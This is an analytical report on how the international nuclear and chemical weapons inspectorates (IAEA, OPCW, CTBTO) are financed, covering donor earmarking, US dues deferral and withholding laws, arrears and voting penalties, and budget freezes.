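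Inspectors had to leave Iran after the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025, though they still visit the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA did not change its cost estimate, and it again expects €4.6 million from donors in each of 2026 and 2027. Including ordinary safeguards, the agency plans to spend €17.4 million on Iran in 2026, about a quarter of it from voluntary contributions.

### How gifts could become influence

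Critics worry that an inspectorate financed in this way will come to serve its donors. Nobody disputes that donors earmark their contributions. The agency's own budget for 2012–2013, quoted in Nuclear Monitor's *IAEA seeks budget for nuclear safety*, described voluntary funds as "unpredictable, often tied to restrictive conditions". Donors also have their own aims. Global Affairs Canada lists two expected results for its Iran grant. The first is information for the director general's reports, which is what an inspectorate produces. The second, "constrained ability for Iran to develop nuclear weapons", is a foreign policy goal, though most members share it.

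Donors also commit money for short periods, so the agency must keep asking for it, and a donor can end a project by not renewing its funding, without having to vote against it. Short-term funding matters most for staff. The agency's salary bill rose by €50.5 million in 2024, partly because it had more donor-funded posts. The director general has capped staff costs at 75% of running costs in the regular budget, and they already stand at 74%, so the agency has little room to move those people onto it. Staff whose jobs depend on a donor have a reason to keep that donor happy, and experienced people may leave when a renewal is in doubt.

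Managers then have an incentive to propose work that donors will fund. In the draft programme for 2024 and 2025, the agency listed €189.4 million a year of unfunded work outside technical cooperation. In 2024 it received €120.4 million for such work, about 64% of the total, so donors in effect decided which part of the list would go ahead. Gifts also seem to follow new campaigns. Contributions to Rays of Hope, a cancer care initiative, fell by €10.6 million in 2024, while those to Atoms4Food, which the agency had launched the previous October, rose by €6.9 million. Donors may have been moving to the newer cause, although the timing of large gifts could also explain these figures.

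There is good evidence that donors shape the size of programmes. Nuclear safety and security receives about 10% of the regular running budget, which all members negotiate, but it accounted for 52% of spending from the agency's main extrabudgetary fund in 2024 (€72.8 million of €141.2 million). Mayhew and Kirsten report that the usual sticking point in budget negotiations is the balance between promoting nuclear technology and the agency's work on safeguards, safety and security. Donors can change that balance without negotiating. The title of a 2019 report on the agency's nuclear security work by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, recommended improvements in "priority setting" and "funding stabilization" (cited by the Congressional Research Service).

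There is much less evidence that donors have influenced what inspectors look for or conclude. Carlson and Tilemann warn that gifts can dilute the agency's neutral character and give donors disproportionate influence, but they present this as a risk and cite no case. Both worked closely with the agency, one as chief of staff to two directors general, so they were well placed to know of a case, though perhaps not free to describe it. Safeguards donors also choose from lists the agency writes, which limits them to work it already wants.

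The most direct accusation comes from Iran, whose mission to the UN in Vienna described in July 2026 a "vicious circle" of extrabudgetary money accompanied by "political orders and demands". In another statement that month, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that the agency spent most of its regular budget on safeguards and left technical cooperation to depend on voluntary contributions. Verification in fact receives 39% of running costs, and the accounts for 2024 record no Iranian payment to the Technical Cooperation Fund. The disputed money was also spent on inspecting Iran. None of this disproves the charge about political demands, but Iran's word is not enough to establish it.

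The lack of documented cases of donor influence is only weak reassurance, because an official who drops a proposal that no donor will fund has no reason to record the decision. The small share of verification funded by voluntary contributions is more reassuring. A donor that withdrew its voluntary funding for safeguards could delay new equipment and training, but it could not stop most inspections. In nuclear security, a few donors could end most of the programme by withdrawing theirs.

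### What a frozen budget would have prevented

Supporters of voluntary funding can reply that without it, the work often would not have been done. By rearranging its own work, the agency could cover only about a tenth of the cost of the interim deal with Iran. The €9.2 million a year for the full deal was 2.7% of its 2015 running budget, which grew by only €6.0 million, or 1.7%, in 2016. Without voluntary contributions, the agency would have had to cut safeguards elsewhere or tell the Security Council that it could not verify the agreement.

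This reply assumes a frozen budget, but several of the largest donors were the governments that froze it. They could have voted for a larger budget, and some would have saved money by doing so. If members had raised all of 2024's extrabudgetary money through dues, total dues would have been 37% higher. At their existing shares, the United States would have paid about €39 million of the increase instead of giving €62.8 million, and Japan about €12 million instead of €27.4 million. China would have paid about €23 million instead of €2.3 million.

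The American and Japanese governments may therefore have paid extra to choose what the money was for. They may also have doubted that they could get a larger budget approved, since an increase needs a two-thirds majority, and China and most developing countries would have had to pay more for programmes that many of them ranked below technical cooperation. Finance ministries also like voluntary contributions because a government can stop them more easily. Probably all of these reasons played a part.

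The Iran work suggests that members can move at least part of the cost of verification from an emergency appeal to the regular budget, which all of them are obliged to fund. But that budget was growing by little more than inflation, so some of the €5.8 million a year probably came at the expense of other verification.

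## How United States law and practice delay or withhold dues

The United States is responsible for about a quarter of the IAEA's dues and 22% of the OPCW's, so its payment habits affect both organizations more than any other member's do. Congress funds dues to more than 40 international organizations, excluding peacekeeping dues, through a single State Department account. It usually lets the department divide the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025). Most of the disputes behind late or missing American dues concern the United Nations, but because the account is shared, they can also affect payments to the IAEA and OPCW.

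### The American calendar

Ever since the Reagan administration withheld dues from UN bodies in the 1980s, the State Department has paid part of its dues a year behind, out of the next fiscal year's money. At the IAEA this applies to 70% of the American share, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department could in principle pay on time in January, because the American fiscal year starts on 1 October.

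The department can therefore pay about 30% of the IAEA's 2027 dues from its fiscal 2027 budget. The rest must wait for the budget for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. Congress often adds to the delay by passing budgets late. For fiscal 2027, it has so far passed only a stopgap law that runs to 11 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026).

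Based on the 2024 figures, the deferred part is about €74 million, or 17.5% of what all members owed the IAEA. Even in a good year, the agency operates for nine months or more without it. If Congress is slow, the late money becomes arrears, even though nobody in the American government has decided to withhold it.

The deferral saved the United States money only once, when it first moved most of a year's dues into the following budget, and ending it would mean a one-time cost of the same amount. At recent rates, the State Department would need about $82 million in a single year on top of its normal IAEA dues of $116.7 million. That is a small sum for the American government, but other organizations would expect the same treatment, and an administration that paid it would gain little support from voters.

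The Congressional Research Service says the United States pays its OPCW dues late simply because the American and OPCW fiscal years differ. The delay can still last most of a year. In September 2025 the State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) listed $20.7 million still to be paid to the OPCW and no payments yet from that fiscal year's money. The department could not commit the funds until 26 September, fifteen days after it notified Congress and four days before the fiscal year ended.

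### Payment in exchange for votes

Congress's broadest attempt to gain influence by withholding dues was the Kassebaum-Solomon amendment, section 143 of *Public Law 99-93* (1985), named after Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations*, it limited American payments to 20% of the budgets of the United Nations and its specialized agencies from fiscal 1987, to apply until members' votes on budget matters were proportional to their contributions. The United States then owed 25%, so the limit cut its payments by a fifth.

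The United Nations could not easily grant votes in proportion to dues, because its Charter gives each state one vote. Amending the Charter needs the approval of two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly instead adopted a procedure for agreeing on budgets by consensus, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). This gave the United States the power to block budgets it disliked, but it gave every small state the same power.

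The IAEA is not a specialized agency. The Congressional Research Service classes it as a "related organization" of the United Nations, so on a strict reading the amendment did not cover it. The deferral, which came out of the same decade's disputes with the United Nations, still affected the agency.

### Deductions for particular countries and programmes

Congress also withholds the US share of spending it opposes. If an organization spends €1 million on a programme Congress opposes and the US share is 25%, the United States deducts €250,000. Members have usually approved the programme as part of a single budget, so the organization may still carry it out and cover the shortfall by cutting other spending.

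Section 307 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 requires deductions of this kind for several countries. At the IAEA it applies to projects in Cuba, but the Congressional Research Service lists exceptions for safeguards, safety inspections and the closing or dismantling of nuclear facilities, so the dispute with Cuba does not reduce funding for that work. The section does not require deductions for the agency's programmes in Iran. It is in the part of the act that deals with voluntary contributions, so it threatens dues less.

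The sums are larger at the United Nations. The State Department's *FY2027 Department of State Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) lists $64.5 million of "policy withholdings" from the UN regular budget in 2026. Since 1994 a law has also capped American payments for peacekeeping at 25% of the budget, while the United Nations charges 26.15%. The difference adds about $62 million a year to American arrears on the 2025–2026 peacekeeping budget of $5.4 billion, even if the administration is willing to pay.

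### The laws on Palestine

Two laws from the 1990s go further and stop all American funding to certain UN bodies. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* explains that they apply to bodies that give the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as member states, or that admit as a state any group without the internationally recognized attributes of statehood. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011. The United States paid UNESCO nothing from fiscal 2012 until it withdrew in 2018.

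Neither law names the IAEA or the OPCW. The earlier one covers the United Nations and its specialized agencies, and the later one also covers "affiliated" organizations. American practice suggests that the OPCW falls outside both. Palestine joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2018, but the United States kept paying its OPCW dues in the next two fiscal years, and the Biden administration later requested money for them. In September 2025 the Trump administration planned to pay all that the United States owed the OPCW.

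This is still only practice, and a future secretary of state could decide that a "related organization" counts as an affiliated one. The IAEA would face the same question if it admitted Palestine as a member. A verification body exists partly to bring every state under the same rules, yet admitting one more state could cost it the largest contribution to its budget.

### The American suspension at the IAEA in 1982–83

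The United States has once withheld money over a decision taken at the IAEA. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. At the General Conference in September 1982, Arab states and their supporters won a vote, 41 to 39, to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out. The Reagan administration suspended US participation in the agency while it reassessed US membership, and withheld the dues it still owed for the year.

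The administration wanted an assurance that Israel could take part fully as a member, and Congress made this a legal condition for payment that winter. In February 1983 Director General Hans Blix certified that Israel remained a full member. The United States resumed its participation and payments after about five months.

Blix could give the assurance without asking any member to back down, because the vote had concerned one delegation on the last day of one conference and had not affected Israel's membership. The conference accepted Israel's credentials the following year. The American threat may have discouraged a repeat, but the original motion had passed by only two votes, so a second one could also have failed without the threat. Section 142 of the 1985 law dealt with American contributions if the United Nations expelled Israel, and Congress wrote similar conditions about the IAEA into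 later spending laws.

The safeguards department had no part in the dispute and could not end it. The suspension was too short to do much visible damage to inspections, but it showed that the largest contributor would stop paying its dues over a political vote by other members.

### The Helms-Biden agreement

By the late 1990s the United States owed the United Nations so much that it risked losing its vote in the General Assembly. Senators Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden negotiated a settlement, which Congress enacted in November 1999. The law authorized $819 million in three instalments and credited another $107 million against the debt, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Before paying, the administration had to certify that the United Nations had met certain conditions.

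One condition was a lower American share, and in December 2000 the General Assembly agreed to reduce the maximum share from 25% to 22%. By December 2002 the United States had received credit for $712 million towards its debts to the United Nations and its peacekeeping operations. The remaining $214 million was for other bodies, such as the Food and Agriculture Organization.

The United States gained from the bargain by paying money it already owed in return for a permanent reduction in its share of the budget. The reduction of three percentage points shifts about $104 million of the UN's $3.45 billion budget for 2026 to other members. The lower ceiling also applies at the OPCW, whose members had no separate say in the bargain. At 2026 dues, it shifts about €2.4 million a year to the other members there.

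### Cancelled money and selective payment since 2025

In the earlier disputes, Congress usually set the conditions and the administration applied them. Since 2025 the administration has taken the lead. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of US membership in all international organizations, and in January 2026 he announced the country's withdrawal from 66 of them. For organizations the country has not left, the administration has relied on rescission, which means cancelling money that Congress has already approved, and on choosing which bills to pay.

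Congress agreed in July 2025 to cancel $201.8 million from the account for dues. On 28 August the president proposed cancelling another $521 million. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows an administration to hold back money for 45 days while Congress considers such a proposal. The fiscal year had only 33 days left, so the money expired before Congress had to decide. The Government Accountability Office considers this manoeuvre illegal. The two steps together removed $723 million, or 47% of the year's appropriation for dues.

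The State Department then had about $407 million left to pay bills of $638 million. It decided to pay $311.5 million, with nothing for the UN regular budget, which was still owed $269.6 million for that fiscal year. The department carried the other $95.7 million into 2026, so the cancelled money does not fully explain why the UN regular budget received nothing. The table shows this plan and the two years that followed for a few of the organizations, in millions of dollars, using figures from the department's 2025 notification and its 2027 budget request.

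| Organization | Owed in September 2025 | Planned payment | Paid from 2026 money by 1 March 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | 269.6 | 0 | 125.0 | 0 |
| IAEA | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.0 | 116.7 |
| OPCW | 20.7 | 20.7 | None listed | 20.7 |
| NATO | 81.9 | 81.9 | None listed | 103.5 |
| World Trade Organization | 28.5 | 28.5 | None listed | 0 |
| International Labour Organization | Not listed | Not listed | 50.0 | 0 |

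The administration has spared the inspectorates in its budget requests. Its request for 2027 cuts the account for dues by 79%, to $292.4 million, but keeps full funding for seven bodies, including the IAEA, the OPCW and NATO. The State Department justifies the choice on the grounds that these bodies contribute directly to American security, economic interests and global stability. The CSIS article *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* notes that the request for 2026 also signalled money for the IAEA and the OPCW.

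Being on the list has not guaranteed prompt payment. Congress approved $1.39 billion for dues in fiscal 2026, close to its usual level, but by 1 March the State Department had not decided how to use 83% of the money available. It had paid $50 million to the International Labour Organization, which the next budget request would cut off, and had listed nothing for the OPCW. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) pointed out that two agencies the department had named as priorities still faced limited funding. The same month, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

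An organization that the United States favours one year also has little protection against missed payments the next. The State Department planned to pay the World Trade Organization (WTO) in full in September 2025. By May 2026, the WTO was preparing to cut its spending by about 10%, partly because the United States had fallen back into arrears, as Le Poidevin reported in *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* (2026).

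In *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (casquebleu newsletter, 2025), Eugene Chen calls the American approach "à la carte". He notes that the United Nations sends a separate bill for almost every peacekeeping mission, which makes it easy to pay for some and not others. The inspectorates bill their members for a single budget, so a government cannot fund only inspections by choosing which bills to pay. It can get much the same result, however, by paying its dues late and giving voluntary money for the work it prefers.

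Congress has resisted only part of this policy. It rejected the administration's cut for 2026 but held back 10% of the money for certain UN bodies until the secretary of state reports progress on matters such as audits, whistleblower protection and bias against Israel. In July 2026 the House passed a bill for 2027 with $799.7 million for dues and peacekeeping, nearly three times the request, but nothing for the UN regular budget.

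### The case for conditional payment

Americans who favour conditions on paying UN dues point to the gap between what the United States pays and how much it can decide. Schaefer (2026), a former member of the committee that advises on how UN dues are divided, made this case to a House subcommittee. The United Nations is charging the United States about $2.2 billion for 2026, more than 184 other members combined, while the smallest payers owe less than $40,000 and have the same vote in the General Assembly. Schaefer told GZERO Media for *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026) that countries with little "financial skin in the game" often vote for budgets that others must fund. On this view, Congress would neglect its duty to taxpayers if it paid whatever the majority approved.

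The complaint that small states drive up spending is stronger against the United Nations than against the inspectorates, because the large payers have long managed to restrain the inspectorates' budgets.

Withholding has nevertheless won reforms at the United Nations. Kassebaum-Solomon helped produce the consensus procedure, and Helms-Biden lowered the American share. In 1994 Congress withheld part of the UN dues until the organization had an independent inspector general (Congressional Research Service 1995), and the General Assembly created an oversight office that year. In each case, Congress put pressure on the General Assembly, which could grant at least part of what Congress wanted by a vote.

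It is harder to say how much withholding dues contributed to these reforms. Other large contributors also wanted tighter control of budgets, and some reforms came from inside the organization. In 1997, while Congress was debating conditions for paying arrears, the General Assembly approved many measures that the secretary-general had proposed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.N. Funding, Payment of Arrears and Linkage to Reform*. Concessions also did not reliably lead to payment. The United Nations changed its budget procedure in the 1980s, but the United States owed large arrears a decade later.

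The latest round has had mixed results so far. In April 2026 the administration reportedly offered to pay a "significant" part of its debt if the United Nations changed its pension system, abolished more senior posts and made changes to counter Chinese influence, among other conditions. That summer it told Congress it would pay $725 million, about 17% of the $4.3 billion the United States owed at the end of April.

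The United Nations has cut its regular budget from $3.72 billion to $3.45 billion and its staffing by 19%. The administration wanted a smaller organization, so in that sense the pressure has worked. But a cash shortage forces managers to cut where they can save quickly, which may not be where money is wasted. Congress also required the State Department to seek written agreements giving American auditors access to the finances of the organizations it funds. In June 2026 the department reported that it had no such agreement with any UN body.

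The State Department may not be able to tell whether its pressure works. In January 2026 its inspector general found that the bureau responsible for UN reform had "struggled to identify practical performance indicators" for tracking results. The Congressional Research Service also says some members of Congress worry that a country behind on its dues finds it harder to argue for its reforms, and that China or Russia could gain influence in its place. China has already used the arrears to criticize the United States. In April its UN mission blamed the UN's financial troubles on the unpaid dues of "its largest contributor", although China was itself $429 million behind on the regular budget in May.

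Withholding dues mostly does not work as leverage over the IAEA and the OPCW. Apart from the dispute over Israel's credentials, none of the conditions described here required them to change how they inspect. When their money is late because of a deferral from the 1980s or a dispute about UN pensions, neither organization can get it released by making a concession.

Congress could reduce this side effect by approving a fixed sum for each inspectorate, as some observers have proposed for UN bodies. Defenders of the present system reply that an administration needs flexibility to respond to wars and disasters. Fixed sums would stop the State Department from spending the inspectorates' dues on another organization, but an administration could still hold the money until it expired, as the administration did in 2025.

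## The test-ban organization and its unpaid American dues

The CTBTO's members pay to verify a test-ban treaty that is not yet in force. It takes effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors when negotiators finished it in 1996, have ratified it, and nine have not. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. The other six (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States) signed, so they belong to the preparatory commission and receive a bill every year. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*. As at the OPCW, the United States and China together are probably billed for more than 40% of the dues.

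### What the stations and the inspectors need

The commission's monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations record shock waves in the ground, the oceans or the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations. If a station is out of order when a bomb goes off, most of the data it would have recorded is lost, so the network needs money all year, even if nobody tests a weapon. In 2025 technicians worked on more than 130 stations, remotely or on site, and the commission sent equipment to 63 host countries.

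The commission has so far put off replacing major equipment by extending its life, but warns that it cannot keep running worn-out equipment. Governments disagree about paying for replacements. According to Mayhew and Höfter, in *Navigating the CTBTO*, some signatories regard the network as provisional until the treaty takes effect and see no reason to maintain it fully before then. Others reply that neglecting it now would make the treaty much more expensive to bring into force, and that the network already produces valuable data.

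Sensors can detect an explosion, but confirming that it was a nuclear test may require people on the ground. Once the treaty is in force, a 51-member council will have to approve each inspection. Until then, the inspection division tests equipment, drafts manuals and trains stand-in inspectors nominated by governments. It employs 33 of the commission's 325 fixed-term staff. The division held full-scale exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and a third opened in Namibia on 10 October 2026 with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) put the cost at N$150 million, or about $9 million. The commission can postpone an exercise by a year without losing any data, so it is easier to save money on this work than on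 the monitoring stations.

### The American decision of 2001

American support for the commission was weakening before George W. Bush took office. In May 2000 a Senate committee proposed $15 million for it, although the Clinton administration had asked for $21.5 million, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Senate Committee Proposes Cut to CTBTO Funding Request* (2000). In March 2001 Senator Helms urged the new administration to withdraw the American signature from the treaty and stop funding the commission, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Helms Urges Bush to Reject CTBT, US Details Plans to Fund CTBTO*. Helms's conditions for paying the UN had become law sixteen months earlier.

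On 21 August 2001 the American representative in Vienna announced that the United States would keep paying for the monitoring network but not for other work, chiefly preparation for inspections. Bleek's *White House to Partially Fund Test Ban Implementing Body* describes the decision as a compromise between officials who thought the United States owed nothing to a treaty it did not intend to ratify and others who wanted the data. A State Department analysis estimated that the work the United States would stop funding made up almost 4.5% of the commission's budget, or about $900,000 of the $20 million the United States owed for 2002. The announcement surprised other delegations, and some asked Washington to reconsider. Russia's foreign ministry objected that a signatory had obligations.

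The administration had a reasonable case for its choice. Inspections will be available only if the treaty takes effect, and the United States was one of the countries preventing that, so it would have been paying to prepare for something it did not expect or want to use. But the resolution that set up the commission requires signatories to pay their whole assessments and does not let them choose which programmes to support.

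It probably helped that Congress paid the commission from an account for nonproliferation, antiterrorism and demining programmes instead of the shared account that covers dues to the IAEA and the OPCW. The nonproliferation account funds projects the United States wants, and each year the administration asked Congress for the amount it considered useful.

### The debt of 2007

The American shortfall soon grew well beyond the inspection money. *Nuclear Weapons*, Medalia's 2007 report for Congress, lists American funding of $16.6 million in fiscal 2002 and between $18 million and $19 million in each of the next three years. For fiscal 2006 the administration cut the figure to $14.4 million over Senate opposition, although the commission had asked for $22 million. The administration blamed tight budgets and denied that it opposed the commission's work, according to the Arms Control Association's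 *CTBTO Funds Rebound in Bush Budget* (2006). The cut fell mainly on the monitoring network, which the administration had promised in 2001 to keep supporting.

Officials told The Washington Times (2007) that the State Department meant to ask for more the next year but missed an internal deadline for revising its figures. Congress again provided $14.4 million. By May 2007 the department had not sent even that, and the press reported that the United States had lost its vote.

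The Washington Times quoted a commission spokeswoman as saying that the United States owed $38 million "since 2002". A month later the CTBTO put the American debt at $28 million. Both figures are right, because the United States paid $10 million on 4 June, between the two reports, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The table breaks down the debt using Medalia's figures.

| Amount | What it was |
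|---|---|
| $38.3 million | Everything the United States owed in May 2007 |
| $23.4 million | The part of this that was the bill for 2007, not yet a year old |
| $14.9 million | The part that was overdue |
| $13.0 million | The payment that would have restored the vote, after credits |
| $28.3 million | What remained after the payment on 4 June |

The phrase "since 2002" was therefore misleading, because more than half of the debt was the current year's bill. The refusal to pay for inspections explains little of the debt. At about $800,000 a year, it came to $4.8 million over six years, or an eighth of the total. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Must Remedy Past U.S. Funding Shortfalls for Global Nuclear Test Monitoring* (2007) estimated that the budgets for 2006 and 2007 had each fallen about $7 million short.

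The United States had already lost its vote on 1 January 2007, not in May, under the commission's 365-day rule, according to Medalia. It had lost its vote for a few months every year since 2002 because it usually paid after the deadline. Few people seem to have noticed. Around the end of 2006 a diplomat warned the Arms Control Association that the United States might lose its vote in 2008 or 2009, apparently with the treaty's two-year rule in mind. Congress had already approved $14.4 million for 2007, which was more than enough to prevent or end the suspension, so the State Department's slowness was at least as much to blame as the administration's policy.

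The penalty did the United States little harm. The commission had taken all its decisions by consensus, and its first meeting of the year was not until June. Eighty-seven of the 177 signatories had also lost their votes. Americans could not take jobs at the commission until the country paid, which worried at least one official who wanted the country's "eyes and ears" there. But the United States still received data from every station, as officials who opposed the treaty pointed out.

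### What the arrears delayed

In June 2007 the commission expected to be $29.1 million short for the year, about a quarter of its budget of roughly $110 million. The shortfall included $4.6 million for the capital investment fund. The United States owed nearly as much as the total shortfall, but the two sums measure different things, and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Iran were also behind on their dues. Tibor Tóth, head of the secretariat, called money "the oxygen for the verification system to breathe" and asked governments for extra contributions. The commission told Medalia that the shortfall made it hard to pay for operating and maintaining existing stations.

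Construction also fell behind schedule. In March 2007 the commission had certified 60% of its stations and laboratories, and it planned to install 90% of the network by 2008. In November 2016 the network was only a little over 85% complete, according to ExchangeMonitor's *CTBTO Chief Highlights Nuke Test Detection System Progress, Need for U.S. Support* (2016). The missing American money probably contributed to this delay, but many sites are remote, and the commission also needs host governments to cooperate. At the end of 2025, after several years of collecting more than 90% of its dues, it still had not started work on 13 stations.

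The United States paid another $3.5 million around the start of October 2007, which restored its vote. It lost the vote again in the new year and regained it on 25 February 2008 with a payment of $23.8 million. That was $5.8 million more than the administration, which still opposed the treaty, had requested for the year. The network's seismic stations had already detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, and a station at Yellowknife in Canada had picked up radioactive traces that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. American intelligence officials also wanted sensors in countries such as Iran and China, where the commission could build stations and the United States could not.

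Barack Obama, who supported ratification, then increased the funding. Medalia (2010) reports $30 million for fiscal 2010 and a request for $43 million for 2011.

The United States has probably paid its share of the inspection programme, though it may never have said so. The commission restores a signatory's vote only when it has paid its overdue bills in full, and those bills cover the whole budget. By February 2008 the United States must therefore have paid an amount equal to all its dues up to 2007, including the part for inspections. In 2016 it was giving about $32 million a year to a budget of about $120 million, which is more than its share. Washington could still have earmarked that money for monitoring. Thomas DiNanno seems to describe both full payment and earmarking in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, written during the Biden administration for the Hudson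 Institute, a conservative think tank. He complains that the United States continued to "fully fund" the commission at $29 million a year, but also praises members of Congress for insisting that the money support only the monitoring system and not overheads in Vienna.

### Paying for part of a budget

The commission continued its inspection programme after the United States refused to fund it. It held its exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008, seven years after the American announcement, and a simulated inspection in Jordan in November 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2010). The United States pays a little over a fifth of the budget, so withholding 4.5% of its dues cut the commission's income by about 1%. The other members could cover that loss or find savings elsewhere. If the United States had withheld all its dues, the commission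 would have had to cut the stations that the American government wanted.

The commission's 365-day rule also made partial payment hard to sustain. A signatory that refuses even a small part of its bill loses its vote after a year, and its later payments go first to the old debt. A government that wants its vote back therefore eventually pays for the programme it rejected. The two-year rule at the IAEA and the OPCW deters this tactic much less, because a member that withheld 4.5% of its dues every year would take about 44 years to accumulate arrears of two years' dues.

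The 2001 decision may still have set a harmful example. Once the United States declared it would pay only for what it found useful, other governments could say the same. Governments that consider the monitoring network provisional could refuse to pay for its maintenance, which costs far more than preparing inspections. In 2016 Lassina Zerbo, then head of the secretariat, warned that countries hosting stations might close them if Washington stopped paying. Representatives of developing countries had asked why their countries should host a station that served a few states unwilling to ratify. No mass closure followed, and Zerbo was arguing for American funding when he gave the warning.

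In 2017 Representative Joe Wilson and Senator Tom Cotton introduced bills to end all American funding for the commission except for its monitoring system, and the House adopted Wilson's version as an amendment to its annual defence bill. The bills did not mention the data centre in Vienna, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission Verification Regime at Risk* (2017), which argued that most governments could make little use of raw readings without it. The 2001 decision must have counted the centre as part of monitoring, because it left only 4.5% of the budget without American support. The centre is now the commission's largest division, with 103 staff, so on a strict reading the bills would have withheld a far larger part of the dues than the administration did in 2001.

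DiNanno's main complaint is that American taxpayers pay twice, because the Defense Department maintains the country's own monitoring stations while American dues help maintain those of other countries. The commission does give some credit for such work, and in 2007 it took $1.6 million off the American bill for services at two stations, in South Korea and Antarctica. DiNanno also points out that a Russian station stopped operating after a failed missile test in 2019, and that China often blocks data from its stations. If he is right, a host government can weaken the network without withholding any money.

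### The vote on debtors in 2020

For years, losing the right to vote hardly mattered because the commission decided by consensus. That changed in 2020, when members had to choose the next head of the secretariat. More than 70 states were behind with their dues that July, partly because of the pandemic. Kimball (2020) reports in *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision* that 29 of them asked to vote anyway under the exception for debts beyond a member's control.

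Members could not agree on which of them qualified, and on 12 October they voted on three proposals, each requiring a two-thirds majority.

| Proposal from | Debtors who could vote | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African states | All 29 applicants | 35 | 42 | 12 |
| Russia | 15, including Iran | 43 | 42 | 14 |
| Canada | 9 in exceptional circumstances | 52 | 20 | 16 |

The United States strongly opposed the Russian proposal, apparently because it would have given Iran a vote. France, Germany and Switzerland supported it. Canada's list passed and included Afghanistan, Libya, Sudan and Yemen. Botswana had also been on the list, but it paid its arrears in time and recovered its vote automatically. The decision left 123 states able to vote, two thirds of the 184 signatories at the time.

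The exception is supposed to depend on why a state could not pay. But the members judging each case were also choosing between Zerbo, from Burkina Faso, and Robert Floyd, an Australian official. The African states' proposal would have let the most states vote, and they may have wanted to help their own candidate as well as debtors in hardship. Floyd won the following May. The rule had finally become a serious penalty, though mostly for poorer states.

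### Dues in 2025 and 2026

The commission collected more than 90% of its dues in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but only about 84% in 2025. That left roughly $22 million of the $139.3 million budget unpaid at the end of the year. China appears to have paid the last of its dues in the second half of December, according to the CTBTO's weekly payment lists. The 31 December list shows 104 signatories as paid in full, including China and Russia, and 20 as paid in part, including the United States. The unpaid 16% was less than the American share of the dues, so the United States must have paid at least a quarter of its bill.

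The missing money had little immediate effect. The commission spent about 96% of its general fund for 2025, presumably from cash it already held. It cannot do that for long. By late August 2026, the United States had paid nothing towards its 2026 dues. This does not yet prove a deliberate refusal, since American payments have often arrived after the end of the year.

Members have meanwhile chosen zero nominal growth for the 2026 and 2027 budgets, though they traditionally let the budget rise with inflation. At 2.5% inflation, the 2027 budget would buy about 5% less than the 2025 one. Members softened the freeze by letting the commission keep $12.4 million of a $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023, which would otherwise have gone back to them. Of the $12.4 million, $9.9 million is for maintaining stations.

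The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the freeze and called on debtors to pay "without further delay". It also noted that the EU and its members were among the largest contributors to inspection technology, which the United States had refused to fund in 2001.

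The 365-day rule again applies to a large part of the membership. At the end of 2025, 83 of the 187 signatories, including the United States, had not paid that year's dues in full. They lost their votes early in 2026 unless they paid first or obtained an exemption.

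## The OPCW's frozen budget

The OPCW's members froze their dues in cash terms for about a decade, a policy the test-ban commission's members have only recently applied to its budget. In July 2021 the secretariat told the Advisory Body on Administrative and Financial Matters, which advises the Executive Council, that the fund behind the regular budget had effectively shrunk by about 22.9% between 2009 and 2020. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fifty-First Session of the Advisory Body* (2021), the secretariat attributed 15.8 points of this to inflation and 7.1 to a "programmatic decrease", apparently cuts in the budget itself. Adding the two figures slightly overstates the loss, and compounding them gives 20% to 22%, depending on how the secretariat measured inflation.

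### What the freeze changed

The policy covered dues, so members could sometimes raise spending without breaking it. In November 2018 they voted for more funding, with China against, according to Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*. The 2019 budget used €1.45 million left over from 2016 for security and for the computer systems of a new team that would identify users of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2018). To keep dues flat in 2021, members moved some travel costs for inspections and training out of the regular budget (OPCW, 2020) and into a special fund, which they filled with money left over from 2018.

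The inspectors' largest task was coming to an end as the budget shrank, so the decrease does not show that they were short of money. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023, which may explain some of the programmatic decrease. But the OPCW also took on new work in those years, including investigating chemical attacks in Syria and improving protection against hackers.

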